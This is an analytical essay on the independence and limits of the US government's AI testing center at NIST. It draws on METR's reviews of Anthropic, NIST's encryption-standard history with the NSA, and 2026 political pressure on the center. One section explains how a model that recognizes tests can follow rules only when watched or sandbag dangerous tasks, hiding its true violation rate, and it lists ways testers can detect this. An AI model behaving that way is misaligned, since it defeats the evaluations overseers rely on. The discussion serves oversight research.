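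METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. An outsider could plot the scores of released models, but could hardly separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more staff or computing power.

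Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. The assessment led many people to expect faster progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those people were relying heavily on METR's judgment of evidence they had not seen.

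Even so, private access lets METR disagree with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

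METR has been frank about the drawbacks of this access. During the four-company pilot, a company could withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither well supported nor very relevant. METR needs good relations with the companies to get access again. The Center needs them too, so it would probably face the same temptations if it got the same access.

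### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. It might follow the rules more carefully during the test, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Training can produce this difference even if the model has no secret plan. Developers reward models for how they behave in artificial situations, so a model can learn to follow the rules more carefully when it sees signs of one, such as an obviously fake company or a suspiciously convenient password.

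Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the cases it classifies as real work, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the tester will see violations in only 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. For a model like this, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of tests it fails to recognize. As such models get better at recognizing tests, the measured rate approaches zero, no matter how often they break the rules in use.

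Testers who see only a model's answers can try to make their tests more realistic, but that becomes harder as models improve. With the reasoning records, they can look for places where the model wrote that the situation seemed artificial. This works only while models write such thoughts down, and developers could accidentally train them not to. With the weights, testers can try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. With the company's logs, they can compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, which is probably the most direct check.

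METR raised this worry in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. For that review, METR (2026) had the unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic. A model could also hold back on the Center's published tests of hacking and chemistry, but these are less exposed to the problem than a test of honesty would be, because testers can encourage the model to try its hardest and check whether the attack works.

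Outside tests are also becoming less informative for simpler reasons. Every model in the GLM-5.2 assessment scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Jake Taylor, who established the Center at NIST and now runs an AI company, warns that AI is improving faster than people's capacity to check it. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he wants public, standardized tests, with formal proofs where possible. A proof is persuasive because anyone can check it, whatever the model was trying to do, but nobody knows how to prove that a model will refuse to help with a bioweapon.

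### How much of the shortfall comes from the mandate

The Center's lack of regulatory power does not explain the limits of its known work. The British institute and METR cannot compel companies either, yet Meta, which has no announced agreement with the Center, gave METR access to an internal model and its raw reasoning. So a company may give access to one voluntary tester and not another for reasons that have little to do with fines.

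A shortage of money and staff is the most likely reason the Center did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals or check the accuracy of its biology answers, and it limits how many uplift experiments the Center can run. ABC News reported that the Center also lost staff in 2026. But METR studied Anthropic's internal data with the equivalent of two and a half people, which even the Center could probably spare for a few months, so a shortage of money cannot be the main reason it has published nothing similar.

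The Center's remit is a better explanation. The Center focuses on hacking, biology and chemistry, where a tester can learn a lot by giving a model difficult tasks. Finding out whether AI is speeding up a company's research, or whether its internal agents are doing things that nobody approved, requires the company's records. Until recently the Center had no clear assignment to ask for them. A provision on AI systems that do AI research, which the House Science Committee added to H.R. 9363, would give it one. NIST's new guidance on incidents during training and evaluation suggests that the Center's interests are widening.

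The mandate would matter more once the Center asked for those records. Anthropic could refuse, or agree and then redact most of the evidence, as it did with METR. If refused, a NIST team investigating a collapsed building can issue a subpoena, but the Center would have to accept the refusal. With the British institute's budget and a wider remit, the Center could probably test as deeply as that institute and METR do at companies that welcome it, but at other companies it would still be limited to what they had released.

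## What encryption standards show about independence from the security agencies

A tester with all the access it wants may still need help interpreting the results. In cybersecurity, the Center's most knowledgeable partner is the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and keeps most of that expertise secret. NIST has worked with the NSA under these conditions since the 1970s, when they began collaborating on encryption.

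The NSA has two conflicting missions. It protects the government's own secrets, so it wants strong encryption, and it reads other people's messages, which is easier when their encryption is weak. A standards agency can accept the NSA's help and still be independent of it. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology wrote in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". To do that, NIST needs the authority to turn the advice down and experts who understand it.

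### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, started looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It asked the public for designs in 1973 and again in 1974, and IBM eventually offered one it had developed for banks. The Bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, DES became the most widely used cipher in the world.

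The NSA was involved from the start. According to its declassified history of the period, an NSA official learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was reworking an earlier cipher, and the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance so that they could work on it together. Some at the NSA did not want to help, while those in favor argued that protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. After those in favor won, the debate turned to limiting the damage, with the idea that a single influential standard might drive out its competitors and leave the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about.

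DES users had two worries. One was about the S-boxes, eight small tables central to the cipher that each turn six bits into four. IBM had changed them during the NSA's review and would not fully explain why. Many outsiders suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without the key.

The real reason was an attack that hardly anyone outside IBM and the NSA knew about, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key with an operation (written ⊕) that flips a message's bits wherever the key has a 1. Since both messages get the same flips, the key drops out of the difference between them:

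(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key, as long as the S-boxes transform it predictably. In a bad S-box, one input difference nearly always leads to the same output difference. IBM's designers required that, for any input difference, no output difference should occur in more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs. A guess about the output difference of one S-box is then right at most a quarter of the time, and the attacker has to guess correctly for many S-boxes in a row.

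*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained the secret changes to the cipher. Coppersmith had been on the design team, which knew by 1974 of the attack that the changes guarded against. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the attack secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers. Two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, had rediscovered and published it by the time Coppersmith's paper appeared. The changes had strengthened DES against the attack, and Biham and Shamir needed about 160 trillion chosen messages to break it, far too many to be practical.

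The other worry was that the key was only 56 bits long, a length the NSA's history describes as a compromise. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. It also reported that IBM had made all the decisions and that the NSA had not tampered with the design. This account probably understates the NSA's influence, since the agency's own historian wrote that it "unquestionably exercised an influential role".

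A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, and an attacker with a fast enough machine can try them all. At a workshop in 1976, most of the experts thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do this in between six months and ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that found a key in four and a half days on average. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed a little over three years for a 64-bit key.

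Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later reviewed the episode for NIST, knew of no technical reason for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer, was more forgiving and noted that a shorter key made the cipher easier to build into 1970s chips.

The NSA gave the Bureau good advice about the tables and bad advice about the key length. The Bureau was poorly placed to tell the difference, because it had little expertise of its own and had hired its project leader from the NSA. Publishing the whole algorithm saved the standard. Critics could object to the key length immediately because anyone could count the bits, and academics could eventually work out what the tables were for.

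### The Computer Security Act and the Clipper chip

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA control over government computers that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. Congress objected to a military intelligence agency having that power. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, it made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for the security of most unclassified federal systems and limited the NSA to technical assistance, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by the privacy group EPIC.

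The NSA got some of this power back two years later through an agreement with NIST. It set up a working group, with equal numbers from each agency, to review NIST's proposed security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved. GAO (1989), Congress's audit office, noted that NIST had also agreed to recognize the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without re-evaluating them.

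Under the agreement, if NIST wanted to publish a cipher that the NSA could not break, the NSA could object on national security grounds and hold it up for as long as the dispute lasted. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto, possibly in conflict with the law. In 2010 the agencies dropped the provision that froze disputed standards but kept the early review.

In the same period, companies were asking NIST for a standard way to exchange secret keys over a network. NIST instead gave them a digital signature method from the NSA that could prove who had sent a message but could not keep the message secret. Almost everyone in industry used a rival method, RSA, which did both.

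The Clipper chip was a more open attempt to help the police and the intelligence agencies. In the early 1990s AT&T was about to sell a device that encrypted phone calls with DES, but it switched to a version with this government-designed chip, which used a secret cipher called Skipjack with an 80-bit key. The government kept a master key for each chip, split between two agencies. With a court order, the police could get both halves and listen to the calls.

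NIST held one set of the half-keys for the Clipper chip. In 1994 it issued a standard for the system without publishing the cipher, so outsiders could not study it as they had studied DES. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that people could use the chip's encryption while bypassing the feature that let police decrypt their messages. Industry and many members of Congress opposed Clipper, and hardly anyone bought it.

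The Clipper chip shows how much of NIST's influence depends on trust. Its cipher, Skipjack, had a longer key than DES and may well have been better. But NIST had agreed to help the police listen in, and companies outside the government were free to ignore its standard.

### A random-number generator with a possible trapdoor

The worst failure was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys without breaking the cipher.

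A random number generator starts with a secret number, called its state. At each step, it uses the state to calculate a new state and an output. Other people may see some of the outputs, for example when a browser sends a random number to a website, but they should not be able to work out the state or predict the next output from them.

Dual_EC does this with two public constants, P and Q. In the real standard, these are points on an elliptic curve, where some calculations are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Powers and remainders behave much the same way, so a toy version can use small whole numbers. In this version, Q = 5, P = 10, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

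If the state is 4, the generator makes the following calculations:

- the new state is 10^4, which leaves 18;
- the output is 5^18, which leaves 6;
- the next state is 10^18, which leaves 9;
- the next output is 5^9, which leaves 11.

Someone who sees the 6 should not be able to predict the 11. But suppose that whoever chose the constants picked Q = 5 first and then calculated P as 5^3, which leaves 10. That person knows the secret number 3. Raising the output to that power gives 6^3 = 216, which leaves 9, and 9 is the generator's next state. The trick works because

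(5^18)^3 = (5^3)^18 = 10^18.

From there the person can calculate the 11 and every later output. Anyone could find the 3 by trying a few powers of 5, but the real constants have about 77 digits, and nobody knows how to find the relationship between two such constants that someone else has chosen. Nobody knows the secret number if P and Q are random, but a party that calculated one from the other knows it and so has a trapdoor. The constants look the same in both cases.

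The real generator also discards 16 of the 256 bits in each output. This adds little protection, because an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and check which one predicts the next output.

### How NIST came to recommend it

The NSA supplied the constants for Dual_EC and proposed it to X9, a banking standards committee that NIST also belonged to. In October 2004, NIST's staff asked where the constants had come from. According to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the 2014 review, the answer was that the NSA had told people not to talk about it.

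In 2005 members of the committee learned that the constants could hide a trapdoor. In 2006 researchers showed that the random-number generator's outputs were slightly biased, which should have been enough to disqualify it. Discarding more bits would have corrected the bias and made the trapdoor impractical, because an attacker would have had too many possibilities to try. The NSA maintained that the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

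NIST published Dual_EC in June 2006 as one of four recommended random number generators. The standard let developers choose their own constants but advised them to use the NSA's, which products needed for federal certification. The NSA argued for keeping its constants because some people had already built products with them. Preneel thought this argument very weak, since two devices can exchange encrypted messages even if they generate random numbers differently.

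Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible trapdoor at a conference in 2007. Responding to a critical article, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and would not withdraw the method. It changed its position only in September 2013, days after news organizations reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards.

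Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew the secret number, though Felten thought it highly likely. Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and Preneel could not rule out that NIST had knowingly helped, because he had not seen all the documents. But NIST was at fault even if the NSA was innocent. Its staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to recommend a method that could have one.

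A trapdoor of this kind is also dangerous to the country that builds it. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with the company's own constant. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced that constant, presumably to read the traffic.

### What the 2014 review told NIST to change

NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisers to investigate, and they appointed seven experts, who found fairly ordinary causes. NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on staff, and the few people on the project spent most of their time on the generators NIST had designed itself. The team also kept poor records of objections, so the same concerns came up repeatedly without anyone having to resolve them.

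The Visiting Committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, draw on outside experts, document its decisions and choose standards by open competition where it could. It also recommended that NIST's leaders seek changes to any rules on consulting the NSA that got in the way of independent work. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the seven experts, went further and wrote that the NSA must have no veto over NIST.

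Felten suggested two ways NIST could have guarded against a trapdoor without having to trust anyone. It could have generated the constants itself at a public event, using a procedure anyone could check, or added a final scrambling step that would have made a trapdoor useless. Lipner recommended that whenever the NSA gives NIST a classified evaluation of a standard, NIST publish an unclassified one that reaches a consistent result.

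NIST took Dual_EC out of its draft standard in 2014 and began to credit the NSA by name for its contributions. NIST says it finished rewriting its procedures in March 2016. The law still requires it to consult the NSA, which seems reasonable because the NSA's advice had sometimes been excellent, as when it improved an early method for taking digital fingerprints of files. Most of the reforms were meant to help NIST recognize bad advice.

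### Open competitions

NIST already had a good model for this. In 1997 it invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a replacement for DES. Teams submitted 21 designs, of which 15 met the entry requirements, and then spent several years trying to break one another's work. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and in 2000 selected a Belgian design, Rijndael, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The NSA later approved AES for classified information.

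In such a competition, each team has to explain its design choices, and its rivals have a strong incentive to find flaws in the explanation. NIST needs to understand published attacks well enough to judge them, which is much easier than finding them, so it doesn't have to be better at cryptography than the NSA. The NSA could still keep quiet about a weakness that everyone else has missed while the design wins, but it would have trouble planting one in a cipher that two Belgian cryptographers designed.

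NIST has used the same approach to prepare for quantum computers, which could eventually break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. It invited replacements in 2016 and issued the first three standards in 2024. Outside researchers broke several of the candidates. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, which had survived years of review, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

The most recent example is HAWK, a digital signature method designed by a team that included Léo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had reached the third round of another NIST competition when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halved its effective key size. A key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break would now take about 2^64, roughly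 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

Anthropic announced the attack on NIST's public forum and released code to demonstrate it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their candidate on July 29, the day after the announcement. NIST still listed it as a candidate earlier that day. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) disproved another of the designers' claims, which failed partly because HAWK's software hardly checked whether a public key was valid.

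HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace it. NIST did not find the flaw, order any response to it, or need a secret agency's opinion. The case suggests that the NSA's lead over everyone else may be shrinking. In 1974 the best attack on a cipher could stay secret for more than fifteen years. A company with a strong enough model can now find a new attack in a few days, though only a handful of companies have such models for now.

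### The NSA and covered frontier models

The Bureau made the decision on DES with advice from the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which AI models are covered, and NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process. Even if NIST had the experts to assess the NSA's judgment, it would have no authority to reject it.

The arrangement is also more secret than DES or Dual_EC was. The NSA hid its reasons for the DES S-boxes and the origin of the Dual_EC constants, but anyone could read both standards, and critics found the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC before NIST published its version. Clipper is a closer parallel because its cipher was secret. A developer whose model falls just above the NSA's threshold cannot check whether the test was sound, or whether a rival's model did equally well but was treated differently.

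Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises companies on the order, points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will be covered, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria. It adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American signals intelligence agency. Foreign users had the same distrust of DES, but they could at least study it.

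The NSA's temptation was obvious with encryption, but it could be tempted to get the threshold for AI models wrong in several directions. A low threshold, for example, would give the government an early look at more models, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software is very useful to an agency that breaks into computers. The order's text in the Federal Register requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives, which might rule out this use, but the White House has not published the framework that would contain the details. There is no evidence that the NSA has misused a model in this way. As with Dual_EC, though, a process that didn't depend on the agency's good behavior would be better.

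This resembles the objection that the Federation of American Scientists published in October 2026, that one agency both sets the threshold and applies it. Mingyan Liu, who proposed that defense research centers assess the models, compares the arrangement to the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check the service and officials make the final decision.

The centers she names would certainly give the government a second opinion, and they are independent of the AI companies, but they are less independent of the NSA. All of them work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the communications and computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A center might hesitate to point out its sponsor's mistakes. Including one with a different main sponsor, such as an Energy Department laboratory,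 would help.

Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get covered models before everyone else. The order has no such criteria. NIST is good at this kind of work, and little of it would have to be secret. NIST could, for instance, require a water company to show that it runs important equipment and can store a dangerous model safely. A company that was turned down would then know why. But the criteria would not help anyone check the threshold.

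### The case for classified expertise

There are good reasons to involve the NSA, and perhaps to put it in charge. Its staff know how skilled hackers work, which matters because a model's danger depends on what people can do with it. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that a model that looks unremarkable in an isolated test could become a potent weapon when someone connects it to other tools and real networks. An agency that builds such systems is more likely to notice this danger than one that mostly runs benchmarks.

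Secrecy can also be justified. The NSA might want to test a model on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or on a copy of a network that the military depends on. Publishing the test would help attackers. A secret agency can also give good advice that it can't explain. The NSA would not justify the new S-boxes in DES, but anyone who had rejected them for that reason would have ended up with a weaker cipher.

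The NSA need not be the only judge. Under Lipner's proposal, the Center would run an unclassified test of hacking alongside the NSA's secret one and publish the result. It already has two suitable tests, which it used to assess GLM-5.2. If a model did far better than its rivals on the Center's test but the NSA decided that it wasn't covered, Congress would know to ask why. There might be a good explanation, such as the secret test measuring something more relevant. For this to work, the Center would have to publish its results on unreleased American models, which it has not done since 2024.

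Members of Congress could also see the classified test. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects confidence in the system to depend partly on the balance between transparency, congressional oversight and security. The Senate did something like this with DES in 1978, when staff with access to secret material investigated the NSA and published a four-page summary. The staff correctly concluded that the NSA had not weakened the S-boxes, but they were less helpful on the key length. They relied on scientists who thought it would be good enough for five or ten years, and DES remained a federal standard until 2005.

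### Where the comparison breaks down

NIST can publish a cipher because the cipher's security depends only on the key. The Bureau made this a requirement for DES, and it makes open competitions possible. Publishing a test of dangerous capabilities is riskier, because developers can train a model on the questions, and some of the questions might teach people how to carry out an attack. An open contest to design the NSA's benchmark could therefore produce a worse one.

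Outsiders also can't examine an unreleased model, which only the developer and the government have, whereas anyone could download HAWK's specification and look for a flaw. Even if the NSA published its whole test, independent researchers couldn't run it until the model was released, and by then the decision wouldn't matter much.

Some of the method would still apply. The NSA could describe the kinds of tasks in its benchmark, how often it repeats them and which tools the model gets, without releasing the tasks. It could publish old tasks once every good model can do them. It could also use a technique from cryptography and publish a digital fingerprint of the test and the threshold before it examines any models. Outsiders could not read the test from the fingerprint, but if the NSA later showed the test to Congress or a court, either could confirm that nobody had changed it to catch or spare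 a particular company.

A bad cipher can stay in bank machines for decades, so a few years of public review are worth the delay. But a threshold for hacking ability may be out of date within months as models improve, and the government has at most 30 days with each model before its release to partners. Anyone who checks the NSA's work will need a clearance and a test ready before the model arrives.

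## Whether a standards agency can withstand political pressure

The NSA could only advise NIST on encryption, but the White House and the commerce secretary can put pressure on NIST more directly. They choose who runs the agency and its AI testing center, and can order either one to stop publishing.

People who ask whether the Center is independent may mean any of three things. Scientific independence is the freedom to reach and report a finding that superiors dislike. Job protection means that those superiors cannot dismiss staff over the finding. Influence means that officials with power over companies take the finding into account. An agency can have one of these without the others. For example, a tenured professor has scientific independence and job protection but may have no influence on policy. A president's favorite adviser may have great influence without any job protection.

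### The battery additive AD-X2

In the late 1940s a California businessman named Jess Ritchie began selling a powder called AD-X2, which he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It was mostly sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, two cheap salts. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had tested battery additives for decades without finding one that worked. When the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office began looking into Ritchie's advertising, they asked the Bureau for help.

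The Bureau's staff added the powder to some batteries, left similar ones untreated, charged both groups in the same way and measured how much electricity they could deliver. The powder made no useful difference. The untreated batteries were essential because a neglected battery often recovers when recharged slowly, which Ritchie's instructions told customers to do. Customers saw their batteries recover and credited the powder.

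Satisfied customers made persuasive witnesses, and Ritchie got many members of Congress to question the Bureau's work. In February 1953 the Post Office stopped delivering his company's mail because it considered the business a fraud. President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, quickly got that order suspended, and on March 24 he asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau's scientists were not objective enough because they "discount entirely the play of the market place". He thought the government should not stop people from buying the powder if they were happy to pay for it. That view is defensible for many products, but customer satisfaction was poor evidence that the powder worked, because recharging alone would have pleased customers just as much.

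Scientific societies protested, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the Bureau's employees were ready to leave. On April 17 Weeks agreed to keep Astin on temporarily while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the battery work. He made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the committee reported that the Bureau's work was sound and the powder had no merit. Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

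The government's scientists won the argument about Ritchie's powder. The Bureau never changed its finding, so its scientific independence survived. Astin had no job protection, and he got his job back because other scientists made the dismissal too embarrassing to defend. The Bureau did not regain its influence when he returned. The Post Office dropped its fraud order in the same month that Weeks reinstated Astin, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case against Ritchie, who could go on selling the powder.

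### Two directors in four months

The Center's first director of 2026 was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department picked him in April, and he was out within days, before he had done anything that could offend anyone. Accounts differ on how he left.

According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the secretary of war had declared it a "supply chain risk". In the Commerce Department's account, which Mitchell (2026) reported on April 23 in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department had chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start. An earlier version of the article described Burns as leaving the Center, but the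 corrected version treats him as not having fully started.

According to both accounts, no test result was involved. If the White House did object to Burns's former employer, the lesson for the staff was that their own past employers could count against them. That would be a serious problem for a small office that needs people who understand frontier models, since most of those people have worked for one of a handful of companies.

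Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was hardly an outsider to the administration. News that he had resigned after three months came on July 20. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed the resignation and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, interim head. The department called it a departure, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced Fall out, though some later accounts treat it as another dismissal. In November the Center still had no permanent director.

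Between these two changes, the department removed a public record. On May 5 it announced the agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. Before the end of the month, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website without explanation. It is also missing from NIST's list of the Center's updates. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves ended, and reporters had already recorded the important parts. But outsiders who want to know which companies have promised to cooperate with the government now have to rely on old news stories.

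### What the publication halt covers

On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that administration officials had told the Center to stop publishing. Other outlets have repeated the story in quite different terms. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a pause in public reports on the Center's model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an end to reports on the capabilities of leading models. By November, ABC News was reporting that the Center had stopped publishing its research altogether.

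The November wording is too broad. Since June the Center has published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, the draft on measuring uplift, and assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST staff outside the Center have also kept publishing.

The halt, then, doesn't cover methods papers or reports on Chinese models. It could still cover reports on American models, and none has appeared. That fits the June order but is weak evidence of what the order said. The Center had published no report on an unreleased American model since 2024, so its list of publications would probably look much the same without an order.

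Officials may also have paused everything in June and soon lifted the pause for Chinese models. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it nine days later, two weeks before the deadline for completing the new testing system. So if there was a general pause, it ended for Chinese models before the system that was supposed to justify it was due.

American models still appear in these reports as points of comparison. The GLM-5.2 report names Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview and gives a score for each. The Kimi K3 report, published six days later, gave only averages for a group of unnamed American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported one of these comparisons, in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on building browser attacks, against an American average of 76.2%. Such an average shows that China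 is behind, but a hospital can't use it to find out which American model is the most dangerous in the wrong hands.

The institutes did not explain why they left out the names. UK AISI and CAISI mention that these models have publicly available versions, which makes protecting unreleased models a less likely reason. The British institute or the companies may have asked for the omission, or the rules may have tightened in the six days between the reports.

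The halt stopped some reports, but it matters more because it made others unlikely. In May, NIST stated that the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Center had published only a handful of them, so most of what the government knew about American models was already private. Before June, though, the Center could have decided to publish more.

### Censorship in Chinese models

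The reports on Chinese models have also stopped covering censorship. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the Center to study whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The Center's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered censorship, but the stated aim of the GLM-5.2 report was to assess capabilities, security and safeguards, not censorship (CAISI, 2026).

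This could be an order from above or a choice by a small staff with other priorities. It would be odd for this administration to suppress the findings, since they make American models look good. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion was much stronger than a set of test scores can support.

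Political framing of this kind is a mild form of pressure, because readers can still check the numbers. The Center's staff don't seem to have skewed the numbers to fit the framing. In May 2026, under the same secretary, they reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper to run than its closest American rival on most tests. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered any of the Center's findings.

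### Two letters from Congress

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Journal reported that Cairncross was one of the officials who had ordered the halt.

Budd supported the executive order and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that the Center should publish its research because researchers and companies build on its findings and its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security holes. He asked the administration to let the Center publish "to the extent possible", which leaves the administration to decide what is possible.

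Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, was blunter in his August 13 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific reasons why Burns and Fall were removed, the agreements disappeared and reports were blocked. He also asked whether the Center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would manage the risks from these models without a permanent director. He wanted answers by September 1. The letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure, which it describes as a resignation on the first page and a White House ouster on the second.

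No reply to either letter appears to be public. The closest public statement to a reply predates both letters. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. In November the White House again did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center. Neither letter could compel a reply, because a congressional committee can subpoena documents but a single senator or the senior member of a committee's minority cannot.

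Astin's supporters did much better in 1953, and they had an easier case to argue. The Bureau's finding was already public, and the Academy's scientists could check it because batteries and powder were cheap. Weeks had attacked a particular result, so showing that the result was right also showed that the dismissal was wrong. Burns had no result to defend. An outside committee also cannot vindicate a report on an American model if nobody outside the government has read it.

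### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn the White House became more directly involved in running the Center. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the Center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job.

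On November 8, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which the Center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. The two accounts may describe the same change. The Center is still legally part of NIST, and NIST's director is still its acting head, but its senior staff now also answer to people outside that formal chain of command. If a finding is withheld, it will be hard to establish who made that decision.

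Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. An administration feuding with one AI company might instead welcome a harsh report about that company's model and rush to publish it. The staff would also answer to Cairncross, who has already helped restrict what they publish.

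The case for the arrangement is that the Center has had very little influence in its current position. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June, Fall had been briefed on what they could do and his office had apparently tested one of them. Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which came from a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. Testers who work near those people could at least explain a result before the decision. Their supporters also hope that a higher profile would bring more money, and it might, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

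Both sides are probably right, because they are talking about different kinds of independence. Closeness to the president can increase the Center's influence while reducing its scientific independence.

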